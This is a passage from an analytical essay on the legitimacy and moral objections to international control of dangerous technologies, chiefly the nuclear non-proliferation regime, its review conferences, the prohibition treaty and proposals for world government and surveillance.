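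The NPT also does poorly on information. The IAEA reports in detail on countries without nuclear weapons, but no comparable body checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states are disarming. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the treaty is probably legitimate but badly flawed. They think members of such an institution should try to reform it and have reason to keep following its rules in the meantime.

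Governments may judge legitimacy by different standards. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what makes an institution legitimate depends partly on the communities that have to accept its authority. For the NPT, those communities include American officials who worry most about cheating and Egyptian officials more concerned about Israel's nuclear weapons.

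### The inequality objection

Unequal rules need a reason that the disadvantaged side can accept. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), Tannenwald finds that reason in the original bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries would give up nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards giving up theirs, so the inequality was supposed to be temporary. Tannenwald argues that the treaty has lost legitimacy because a "transformation regime", meant to lead to a disarmed world, has become a "status quo regime" that manages nuclear weapons for the benefit of those who have them.

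She describes several complaints. One is that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have their own weapons and their allies have American protection, while other countries must rely on law and goodwill for their security. Another is that the Security Council punishes the spread of nuclear weapons but has no matching role in disarmament. A third is that countries without the bomb must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five choose which of their plants to open to inspection.

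The last complaint is that rich countries are narrowing the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and some American officials and experts began to call this promise the "gold standard" for nuclear trade. In 2013 South Korea objected that the United States allowed Japan to enrich and reprocess but would not allow South Korea to do so, although both countries are American allies.

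Critics of this argument say that countries decide whether to build a bomb in response to their enemies, and that complaints about fairness are an excuse. Christopher Ford, a former American official, observes in New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* that disputes over who may possess other powerful technologies have not usually been framed in such moral terms. Tannenwald replies that many of the complaints come from countries that are not seeking a bomb and so don't need an excuse.

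Tannenwald also thinks the resentment has practical effects. Countries that support the NPT have refused to make stricter inspections compulsory, tighten the rules on withdrawal or accept international ownership of enrichment. They have also been slow to join the United States in pressing Iran. She attributes this mainly to the unfairness of the proposed burdens, but accepts that security and money also matter.

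It is hard to tell from diplomats' public statements whether a government objects to inspections because they are unfair or because it has commercial secrets to protect. Brazil's delegate warned in 2013 against adding to the imbalance between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, but Brazil also wants to protect the technology in its enrichment plant. Unfairness is a more respectable reason for refusing inspectors than commercial secrecy. Even so, the argument is useful partly because other governments find it persuasive.

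### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began largely as a response to India's nuclear test in 1974, but in July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its usual rule, so India could buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons.

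Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more plants under inspection. Indian leaders saw it as correcting an old injustice. They had always said they would join the treaty only if the five committed to a timetable for disarmament. India had also never promised to do without the bomb, so unlike North Korea, it had not broken its word.

The exemption was still a bad deal for the countries that had made that promise. They had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, partly in return for nuclear trade, and India now had the trade while its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. Imported fuel could also free India's own uranium for bombs. Tannenwald concludes that the deal made proliferation by some countries look acceptable. The United States also wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer for its nuclear industry, which made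 it harder to defend the exemption as a neutral rule.

Pakistan asked for the same treatment but did not get it. It then blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Its delegate blamed the "discriminatory waiver" and added that it would let India build up a larger stock of material than Pakistan. Pakistan was objecting on both fairness and military grounds, and might have blocked the talks on the military grounds alone. No NPT member left the treaty over the waiver.

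### Nye's defence of inequality

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, accepted that the NPT was unequal and argued that this could be justified. In a column in the Taipei Times (2005), he imagined countries judging the matter impartially and with an eye to the consequences. He thought they could accept that only some of them had nuclear weapons, on four conditions:

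- the weapons serve only for self-defence
- their owners take special steps to make their use less likely
- the weapons help to protect the independence of all states
- the owners reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit

Nye objected to the claim that a country is entitled to take the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, because others would share that risk. The country's neighbours might arm in response, as India did after China and Pakistan did after India. Accidents and thefts would become more likely, and the people harmed could live anywhere. Nye thought more nuclear weapons would make everyone more cautious, as some theorists expect, only if governments had reliable control over the weapons, there were no serious civil wars, and leaders could resist striking a rival's new arsenal before it was ready.

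The number of possible nuclear confrontations rises much faster than the number of nuclear states, which supports Nye's case. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300, though the danger would not grow eightfold because most pairs are not enemies. But the same arithmetic counts against the five, since cutting the number of nuclear states from nine to four would leave only six pairs. Nye's reasoning therefore supports a limit on nuclear states more strongly than it supports any particular country's claim to be one of them.

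In a late column, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (The Jordan Times, 2025), Nye wrote that most states accept some inequality because "anarchic equality", in which every country is free to arm, would be more dangerous. His opponents usually mean a different kind of equality, in which no country has the bomb. Nye considered that a worthy long-term goal but unrealistic for now, because nine mistrustful governments would have to disarm together and the most likely cheaters would be secretive dictatorships.

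This is a good argument against disarming immediately, but it gives the five wide discretion. They decide when political conditions permit reductions, and their own rivalry is a large part of those conditions. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot tell whether the five are waiting for safer conditions or have decided to keep their arsenals.

Nye wrote in 2005 that the NPT came close to meeting his conditions, a claim that is harder to defend now. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to his later work, points out that Russia's nuclear threats against Ukraine broke assurances it had given to countries without nuclear weapons, including Ukraine. Russia was not using its arsenal to protect another state's independence. By Nye's own test, the case for unequal possession is now weaker, although the dangers of further spread he described remain.

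### The bargain of 1995

Countries without nuclear weapons had one real chance to renegotiate, when the NPT's first 25 years ran out. A majority of members could then extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states wanted it to be permanent, so the other members could ask for something in return.

Members made the treaty permanent in May 1995 without a vote. This was part of a package with a stronger review process and a set of principles that included finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. According to Tannenwald, these principles went beyond the duty to negotiate and stated for the first time that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons. Members also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and other Arab states had been unwilling to accept a permanent treaty while Israel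 stayed outside it, and Tannenwald says that without the resolution they would have insisted on a vote.

The results were disappointing for the countries that had made the concession. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine required countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In 2000 members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, but at the next conference the United States and other nuclear powers would not acknowledge them as commitments. Members also promised a conference on the Middle East zone for 2012, but it did not take place. In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting, and its ambassador said the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

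The bargain had the same flaw as the sequence the United States proposed in 1946: one side gave up something it could not get back in exchange for promises the other could abandon. Buchanan and Keohane mention that states could be asked to reaffirm their consent periodically. NPT members gave up that opportunity in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely. Each can still withdraw, but most would be less safe if they did, so threatening to leave gives them little leverage.

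### Three failed conferences

The review conferences became the main place to complain about unkept promises. They can adopt a final document only by consensus, and the last three ended without one. In 2015 the United States refused to accept a plan for another Middle East conference. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine.

The 2026 conference came closer. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page draft early and cut it to eight pages over four weeks. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to take out commitments that would have bound them. United Nations records list many passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including:

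- a statement that disarmament was urgent
- the principle that a permanent treaty did not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons
- criticism of countries that were expanding or modernising their arsenals
- references to a successor to New START and to promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- support for moratoriums on making fissile material for weapons
- stronger language on legally binding promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none

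Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea, safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, and stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. The non-nuclear majority did win one argument, keeping support for the test-ban treaty in the text despite American opposition.

A change to the reporting rules attracted less attention but mattered for accountability. Earlier drafts would have required the five to report on their own progress in open discussion during every review cycle. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the final day, the last draft required this only in the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". That probably meant excluding campaign groups and international organisations, the outsiders whom Buchanan and Keohane rely on to check officials' claims.

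The final dispute was about one sentence in the paragraph on compliance: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected plants. Viet decided on 22 May not to put the draft forward, so neither country had to block it in public.

Iran had promised much the same thing when it joined the treaty, and its president repeated the promise in the memorandum he signed with the United States less than four weeks later. Iran therefore seems to have objected mainly to being singled out. Negotiators had removed the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia but left the one that named Iran. American diplomats could answer that Iran was the member still in breach of safeguards.

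Iran may not have been the only obstacle, since Elbahtimy thinks other disagreements could also have blocked the draft. Elbahtimy also found that even many of the treaty's traditional supporters had lost interest in the draft by the end. The five had removed most of what those supporters wanted.

### Did the failures change anyone's behaviour?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the conference that the NPT's legal obligations remained in force. A final document can interpret those obligations or add political promises, but inspectors can work without one. No member has left the treaty since its review conferences began failing to agree on a final document in 2015.

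It is also hard to find a country that changed its compliance because a conference failed. Iran began to exceed its enrichment limits in 2019, after the United States left the nuclear deal, and stopped cooperating with most inspections in 2025, after the bombing. Russia threatened Ukraine for reasons unrelated to the conferences. New START expired three months before the 2026 conference met. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 had also ended without a final document, and the treaty survived.

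Elbahtimy finds this reassurance misguided. He argues that treaties get their strength from governments' continued acceptance, and that three failed review conferences in a row have weakened the NPT. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. They may be right, but the failed conferences could be more a symptom of the NPT's problems than a cause. The conferences failed because of disputes over Israel, Ukraine and Iran, which would have divided governments anyway.

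Any damage from a loss of legitimacy is more likely to appear in countries' refusal to accept new obligations. The Additional Protocol is still voluntary, and NPT members have not agreed on a penalty for leaving the treaty. Most governments would break the NPT only if they wanted a bomb, and an unsuccessful meeting does not make a bomb more useful. Refusing a new inspection duty has much milder consequences for them. This evidence suggests that a loss of legitimacy has slowed improvements to the regime but has not yet caused members to abandon it.

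### The prohibition treaty

Some governments responded to the slow pace of disarmament by writing a treaty with the same rules for every member. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021. Members must keep their existing safeguards, so the treaty adds to the NPT without replacing it.

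Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 with a message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urging more countries to ratify, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Four days later, the delegates agreed on a final text, which NPT members had been unable to do in May (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). In *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, Parke (2026) counts 101 countries that have signed or joined. Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, welcomed its members' pledge to challenge the "dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence".

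Agreement was easier because the countries with the most to lose were absent. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban, and neither have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

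The prohibition treaty treats states more equally than the NPT but has achieved much less, since it has not removed a single warhead. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, but that could take decades, and there is little sign of it yet in the nuclear states. The treaty does at least undermine the excuse that equal rules are impossible to write, though the difficulty is getting powerful countries to accept them.

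### Choices for a new regime

Anyone designing international control of another technology would have to decide how countries vote. Consensus protects every member, but it also lets any one of them block agreement. If each of the 130 delegations at the 2026 conference independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing a given text, all of them would accept it only about 27 per cent of the time. Real delegations influence one another and can amend the text, but the example shows how little opposition it takes to prevent consensus.

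Weighted votes make decisions easier and can keep powerful countries involved, but they risk creating a body that answers only to those countries. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, reduced this risk by requiring some support from smaller members for its most important decisions. A regime could also use different rules for different questions. In the nuclear regime, for example, the IAEA's Board finds a breach by majority vote, while amendments to the NPT require much broader support.

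Sharing the benefits gives countries that accept limits something in return. With a dual-use technology, though, the benefit may be what the regime is trying to contain. Supplying a product is safer than supplying the means to make it, which was the idea behind the IAEA's fuel bank. Iran's ambassador still called the bank "nuclear apartheid", because he saw it as a step towards taking away the right to enrich uranium.

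Time limits can make an unequal start acceptable. America's partners in Intelsat accepted an American majority of the votes because the terms were interim. An expiry date is more dangerous in a treaty against weapons, since countries may start preparing for the treaty to end as the date approaches. It would be safer for the privileges to expire than the ban. The NPT could have combined a permanent ban with a requirement that the five recognised nuclear powers seek renewed approval of their special status every ten years. Members would still have had no way to disarm a nuclear power that lost the vote, but the five would have had to defend their record.

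Reciprocal duties work best when members can check that others are meeting them. Under the NPT, inspectors verify that states without nuclear weapons keep their specific promise not to build them, but nobody verifies the nuclear powers' vague promise to work towards disarmament. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban and inspections on everyone, but the great powers accepted it when they no longer much wanted the weapons. Where great powers insist on keeping an advantage, they could still accept the same inspections of their civilian plants as everyone else, or take on a measurable duty each time they ask others to accept a new one.

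The last choice is between a small club and universal membership. Urenco's three governments can run their enrichment business without much affecting anyone else's rights, because their agreement binds only themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is harder to justify, since it sets terms for countries that aren't members and made an exception for India that many of those countries opposed. But a club can act faster than a universal body, which may take decades to agree. A small group that has to begin alone will have a better claim to set rules for others if it publishes its conditions of entry and applies them equally to friends and rivals.

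## What are the moral objections to international control?

Fair voting rules and open conditions of entry would answer some complaints about who controls a technology, but not the objections that nobody should hold such power or that control demands too great a sacrifice. Many of these objections date from the first years after Hiroshima, when prominent writers thought only a world government could control the bomb. Critics were therefore often arguing about a far more powerful body than the IAEA, and their objections do not all apply equally to a narrower one.

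### Could the controller become a tyrant?

The fear of concentrated power rests on three premises:

- a body that can suppress a technology everywhere must be stronger than any government that wants to keep it
- if that body abused its strength, no outside power could remove it and its victims would have nowhere to flee
- any institution with that much power is likely to abuse it eventually

If all three are true, control on this scale could produce a tyranny that nobody could end.

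In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Kant wrote that independent states are in a condition of war unless a federation keeps the peace between them. He still preferred this condition to one power absorbing the rest into a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a world ruler would create a "soulless despotism" that would eventually collapse into anarchy instead of bringing lasting peace.

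Scholars disagree about why Kant objected to a world state. Some think he opposed only the conquest that would create it. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) argues that he also feared the state itself, however it began. Kant hoped that an informed public, arguing openly, would push rulers towards reform, but the affairs of a world state would be too remote to hold most people's interest. Ordinary rulers also have to leave their subjects some freedom, because they need trade and industry to keep up with neighbouring states, whereas the ruler of a world state would have no foreign rivals.

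The lack of rivals could also make a world government milder. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay by Campbell Craig, takes this reply from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government could not plausibly do so. Both effects seem real, and it is hard to say which would be larger. But a body that searches for secret bomb factories could always claim that one more was hidden somewhere and demand emergency powers to find it.

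The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave a different reason to expect tyranny. In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), he argued that people cannot create a government by decree, and that a government can do little to unite people who do not already form a community. A country's police can keep order because most citizens obey the law without being forced. Niebuhr thought the world's ties of trade, fear of war and some sense of common obligation were too weak to support a government. He added that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but never because they feared each other. A world authority would therefore be weak or have to rely on force. Fagley (2021), in *World Government vs. World Community*, a reprint of a 1946 essay, similarly warned that a "world monopoly of power" would not bring a just or durable order without shared values.

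According to Craig's essay, Niebuhr had decided by about 1960 that thermonuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though he could not say how to create one. This does not refute his earlier argument, because he had warned in 1949 that a world order can be desirable without being achievable.

Albert Einstein accepted that a world government might become tyrannical. In an October 1945 article, reproduced in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he wrote, "But I fear still more the coming of another war". He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. He also thought that refusing a world government would not avoid the danger of tyranny, because he expected the last great war to leave one victor ruling everyone by force.

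Research since the 1980s has strengthened the case for fearing war more in one respect. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) describes this research, which concerns how soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. A large nuclear war might kill billions of people and perhaps end the human species.

The comparison also depends on how likely each disaster is. Einstein thought war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, but more than eighty years have passed without a war between nuclear powers on the scale he feared. Luck probably played a part, especially in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Still, if war is possible but not inevitable, it is harder to justify accepting a serious risk of permanent tyranny to prevent it.

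Einstein's own plan shows how easily such a body's powers could grow. His world government could have intervened wherever a minority was oppressing a majority, and he named Argentina and Spain. He agreed that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union but did not consider this a threat to peace. The new government would therefore have judged other countries' internal politics while sparing one of its own founders. In 1947 he also wanted to forbid members to leave, and admitted that this created a risk of civil war (quoted in Sullivan, 2008, *Einstein Writes*). In *Arms Can Bring No Security*, Einstein (1950) proposed a more modest "restricted world government" that would decide only questions of immediate concern to the nations' security.

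In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy and a world state, and that governments can provide it by restraining one another. One of his suggestions, discussed in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney 2016), is that a global agency should hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. Neither a government nor the agency could launch the weapons alone. A body that can only refuse permission is much harder to turn into a tyranny than one that commands an army. The weakness of this arrangement is that governments would still have the weapons and could try to replace the locks that require the codes.

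Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force. That arrangement lasted for more than seventy years but ended in a civil war after southern states tried to leave. Craig raises a more immediate problem in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. He thinks illiberal nuclear powers would reject a system of mutual restraint because it would amount to American domination. In 1946 the American military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could reassure everyone. But governments that would refuse Deudney's partial restraints would have even more reason to refuse to hand over all their nuclear weapons.

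A body that controls one technology is much less threatening than a world government, especially if, like the atomic authority proposed in 1946, it has no army. It would be more dangerous if it kept its own weapons, or if its technology gave whoever held it power over everyone else, as some people fear a single AGI project would.

Kant called a government despotic when the same person made the laws and carried them out. To guard against this, an inspectorate should not write its own rules, judge violations or punish them. The nuclear regime largely follows this principle, because governments rather than inspectors judge and punish violations. The drawback is delay and deadlock, as in the case of Iran.

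### Forcing countries to join

Universal control requires every country capable of developing the technology to take part, but some may refuse. Supporters of control must then either accept incomplete control or threaten the countries that refuse. They cannot credibly threaten war unless they are ready to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. If such an attack is always wrong, there may be no acceptable way to make control universal.

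The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" that only a world government could prevent a ruinous atomic war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the article in October 1946. Five American periodicals had already turned it down, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, a catalogue of his letters. Russell hoped the Soviet Union would join a world government willingly. If it did not, he thought the West should apply pressure, even at the risk of war, and he was fairly sure that the Soviet government would then give way.

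*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows that until 1948 Russell publicly supported threatening the Soviet Union and expected the threat to succeed, though critics have often accused him of simply wanting to bomb it. In September 1945 he privately said that he "should not dream of advocating" an outright American war of conquest. He considered a war justified only if the country concerned had refused peaceful persuasion, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, and the new world government would be democratic and make later wars less likely.

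By May 1948 Russell had lost this optimism, and he told the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this Russell's only endorsement of a threat that he expected to fail, and finds it much harder to defend than his earlier position. But the earlier position also required a willingness to fight. As Russell said in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". If Stalin had called it, most of the people killed would have had no say in his decision.

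A calculation with invented numbers shows why he found the argument tempting. Suppose a threat has an 80 per cent chance of success, and a refusal would lead to a war that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 2 million lives. If doing nothing leaves a 1 per cent chance of a later war that kills 500 million, the expected loss is 5 million, so the threat seems better. But almost any government that fears a rival's future weapons could make a similar calculation. In 1946 the Soviet Union could have used one to justify attacking the United States.

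The military balance was also less favourable to the West than Russell supposed. He expected a short war, but the United States had few atomic bombs and the Soviet army in Europe was very large, so a threat might have led to a long war that the West could not be sure of winning.

Just-war theory, which concerns when war is permissible, distinguishes pre-emptive attacks, which try to stop a blow that is about to fall, from preventive attacks, which remove a danger that might develop later. Many writers accept pre-emptive attacks in narrow circumstances and reject preventive ones. In the 1840s the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster held that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows somewhat earlier action if an enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing for it, and would become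 much more dangerous with delay. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1946, and Russell wanted to threaten it for refusing to join an international government, so the war he was prepared to risk would have been preventive by either standard.

Defenders of preventive war reply that these standards are out of date. They argue that a country with a hidden nuclear weapon could strike with almost no warning, so its enemies may have to act before an attack is imminent. The American government made this case in 2002, the year before it invaded Iraq. It was wrong about Iraq's weapons, which illustrates the danger of going to war over what another government might do, though this error does not show that every preventive attack is wrong. The June 2025 strikes on Iran also look preventive, because nobody had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

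Punishing a country for breaking a treaty is easier to defend than forcing it to sign one, because a member has already accepted the rules. This argument does not justify attacking a country that never joined the treaty or one that lawfully left it. It also does not justify unlimited force, since the people being bombed may have had no part in the violation.

Einstein proposed a better way to persuade the Soviet Union. In 1948 he too wrote to Marseille, who had sent him a plan to enforce world peace. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes his advice to show Russia that it could gain nothing from aggression and would benefit from joining a world government. The Russians might then take part "without compulsion". Russell could have answered, perhaps rightly, that no inducement would have been enough for Stalin. If so, the choice was between incomplete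 control and a war that would have been very hard to justify.

A regime could reduce the problem by making membership valuable and by allowing force only after a collective decision, and only against members that commit serious, specified breaches. It could also promise never to use inspection or enforcement to overthrow a government. This promise would have addressed one of Saddam Hussein's reasons for obstructing inspectors, though he would have needed grounds to believe it. Kant wanted a similar ban on forcible interference in another state's constitution.

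### Watching everyone

Some technologies may be too easy to make for inspections of a few factories to contain them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined this possibility in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless people take extraordinary precautions. For example, physics might have allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning such ordinary materials would be hopeless, and a few people among billions would want to use the bomb.

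Bostrom hypothesised that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it harmed them too. Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he did not claim to have proved it.

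A small risk from each invention can add up. If each one has an independent chance *p* of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in *n* inventions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand inventions would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one black ball.

Bostrom thought stronger global governance could protect the world from dangerous states, and "extremely effective preventive policing" could protect it from individuals. In his most extreme illustration, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones that recorded continuously. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to human officers. He presented this as a possible response to a black ball and did not recommend that governments build it now.

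One moral objection to such a surveillance system is that nearly everyone it watched would be innocent. Constant observation would change what people felt free to say, read or organise, and would help officials find and punish their critics. Even if the system prevented a disaster, it would take away the privacy people need to live freely and hold their rulers to account.

Mistakes would add to the harm. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 out of 8 billion, is planning mass murder. Software that caught 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people. Officers would have to investigate around a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

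Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), worry that fear of human extinction can make extreme measures seem reasonable, and want more attention paid to slowing dangerous technologies. Governments can also reduce the risk from new technologies by choosing which research to fund and by developing a vaccine or detector before the weapon it would counter. Bostrom supported this approach but doubted that it would be enough if many independent groups could still do dangerous research.

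Surveillance might also cause a catastrophe of its own by making a totalitarian state permanent, so this objection concerns safety as well as liberty. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that contact with freer countries had helped to weaken totalitarian governments. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and better surveillance could help it crush opposition and last much longer. Bostrom also warned that building the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use them.

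Leaving dangerous technologies uncontrolled can also reduce people's liberty. Deudney argues that nuclear arsenals have made governments more secretive and less accountable, and that counterterrorism measures have eroded individual rights. This weakens the surveillance objection in the nuclear case, because the weapons have already reduced people's freedom. It is a weaker reason to give up more freedom now to guard against an invention that may never appear.

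How much surveillance a regime needs depends on the technology. Most nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of plants and leave ordinary people alone, although the 1946 consultants expected that a system based only on inspection would also keep track of scientists. AI is harder because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, ordinary people use it on everyday devices, while specialists handle the ingredients of nuclear technology. Wherever possible, regulators should control a scarce ingredient before they consider monitoring users.

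Bostrom suggested "structured transparency" for cases where some monitoring is unavoidable. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with identities hidden where possible. This would prevent many ordinary abuses. A government that gained control of all the bodies could still change the rules and misuse the information already collected, so it would also be wise to collect as little as possible.

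### Who would have to go without?

Controls on a dual-use technology can also deny people its benefits. Poorer countries are likely to lose the most, because rich ones often have the technology already or can afford an alternative. If people in poorer countries did little to create the danger, it seems unfair to make them give up those benefits to reduce it.

International controls can block medical supplies that civilians need, as happened under the sanctions on Iraq. After the Gulf War, a member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could hold up imports that might have a military use. Joy Gordon's *Cool War* (2002) describes how, in early 2001, the United States blocked $280 million of medical supplies, including vaccines for children. American officials argued that Iraq might turn the weakened organisms in the vaccines into weapons. European experts said this was impossible. The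 United States released the supplies in March, after newspapers reported the story.

The harm from restrictions on energy or industry is usually less visible, but it accumulates. If a country's economy grew by 4.5 per cent a year instead of 5, after twenty years it would be about 9 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. A government with many poor citizens could reasonably ask why they should accept that loss when the countries demanding controls have already grown rich.

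The best reply is that people in poorer countries also have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. A nuclear winter would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, and those that relied on imported food might suffer most. This gives poorer countries a reason to want effective control, but not to accept whatever terms richer countries choose, because they could benefit from the regime and still bear an unfair share of the burden.

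The value of a new technology is also hard to predict. In 1945 Einstein expected atomic energy to become a great boon eventually, but not for a long time, and he called it a menace for the present. If he had been right, a delay would have lost little benefit. But by 1956 a nuclear power station was supplying Britain's public grid. Regulators who underestimate a technology may therefore withhold much more than they realize.

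Sometimes we can keep the benefit and remove the danger. Hospitals scan patients using technetium-99m, a radioactive substance obtained from molybdenum-99. Most producers used to make molybdenum-99 by putting highly enriched uranium in a reactor. In 2010 a South African company began to supply large amounts made from low-enriched uranium, and most other big producers have since switched. Patients still get their scans, and less bomb-grade material moves around the world.

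Supplying the product does not always answer the objection. A country that buys reactor fuel gains electricity but not the skills, jobs and independence that come from making the fuel itself. Iran's stake in Eurodif did not even secure the fuel, and the IAEA's fuel bank does little for countries that cannot afford to pay in advance.

A fairer regime would give countries a right to the benefits and make richer members pay for safer substitutes. It would also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to block a sale. For example, a hold on medical supplies could expire after 30 days unless an independent panel found them dangerous. The snapback mechanism for Iran also relied on an automatic outcome, but in this case the outcome would favour patients.

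### Does regulation make the bomb respectable?

Many campaigners for nuclear abolition think that arms control can do harm even when it makes war less likely. They argue that rules about numbers, testing and safety make the weapons seem manageable, which reduces the pressure to get rid of them. They also object on moral grounds that a government or campaigner who helps to write those rules accepts that some countries are allowed to threaten to kill millions of people, which nobody should accept.

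Richard Falk, an American international lawyer, accepts that some arms control may be prudent but warns that it is now likely to lead away from a world without nuclear weapons. He also argues that managing nuclear weapons produces a "nuclear apartheid" that the NPT has partly legalised, and that it depends on powerful countries for enforcement. In *Joan Rohlfing on "The Myth of 'Just' Nuclear Deterrence"*, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises a related objection, calling deterrence a "straightjacket" from which the world should free itself. Her organisation nevertheless works on practical ways to reduce nuclear danger, so rejecting deterrence need not mean rejecting every form of management.

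The partial test ban of 1963 is good evidence for the practical claim. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring it about, but once most testing moved underground, fallout became a much smaller problem and the public paid less attention. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place after the treaty. Still, the treaty protected people's health, and it is not clear that further protest would have won a complete ban.

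Deudney describes arms control and abolition as points on a continuum from "shallow" to "deep" arms control. Both aim to make nuclear use less likely and to lengthen the time between a decision to use the weapons and their launch. The large reductions after the Cold War support this view, because governments had to count, inspect and dismantle weapons, and would need the same skills to reach zero. But the cuts stopped far short of zero, so progress along the continuum is not automatic.

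Falk (2015) concedes that a sharp contrast between arms control and disarmament can mislead, but still finds it illuminating. The disagreement is partly about how long arms control delays abolition. Suppose that abolition would end all risk of nuclear war. Without arms control, the risk is 1 per cent a year, but public alarm brings abolition after 30 years. With arms control, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent a year, but abolition takes 60 years. The chance of war before abolition is about 26 per cent in both cases. In this example, arms control that halves the annual risk is worth having if it less than doubles the wait for abolition.

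Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is little reason to think that abandoning arms control would bring abolition soon. The Carnegie Endowment observes that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel feel too threatened to consider giving up their weapons, and that nobody can force them to. No treaty has limited American or Russian nuclear forces since February 2026. That is a short period to judge from, but so far the lack of limits has brought danger without leading either government to disarm, as some abolitionists might hope it would.

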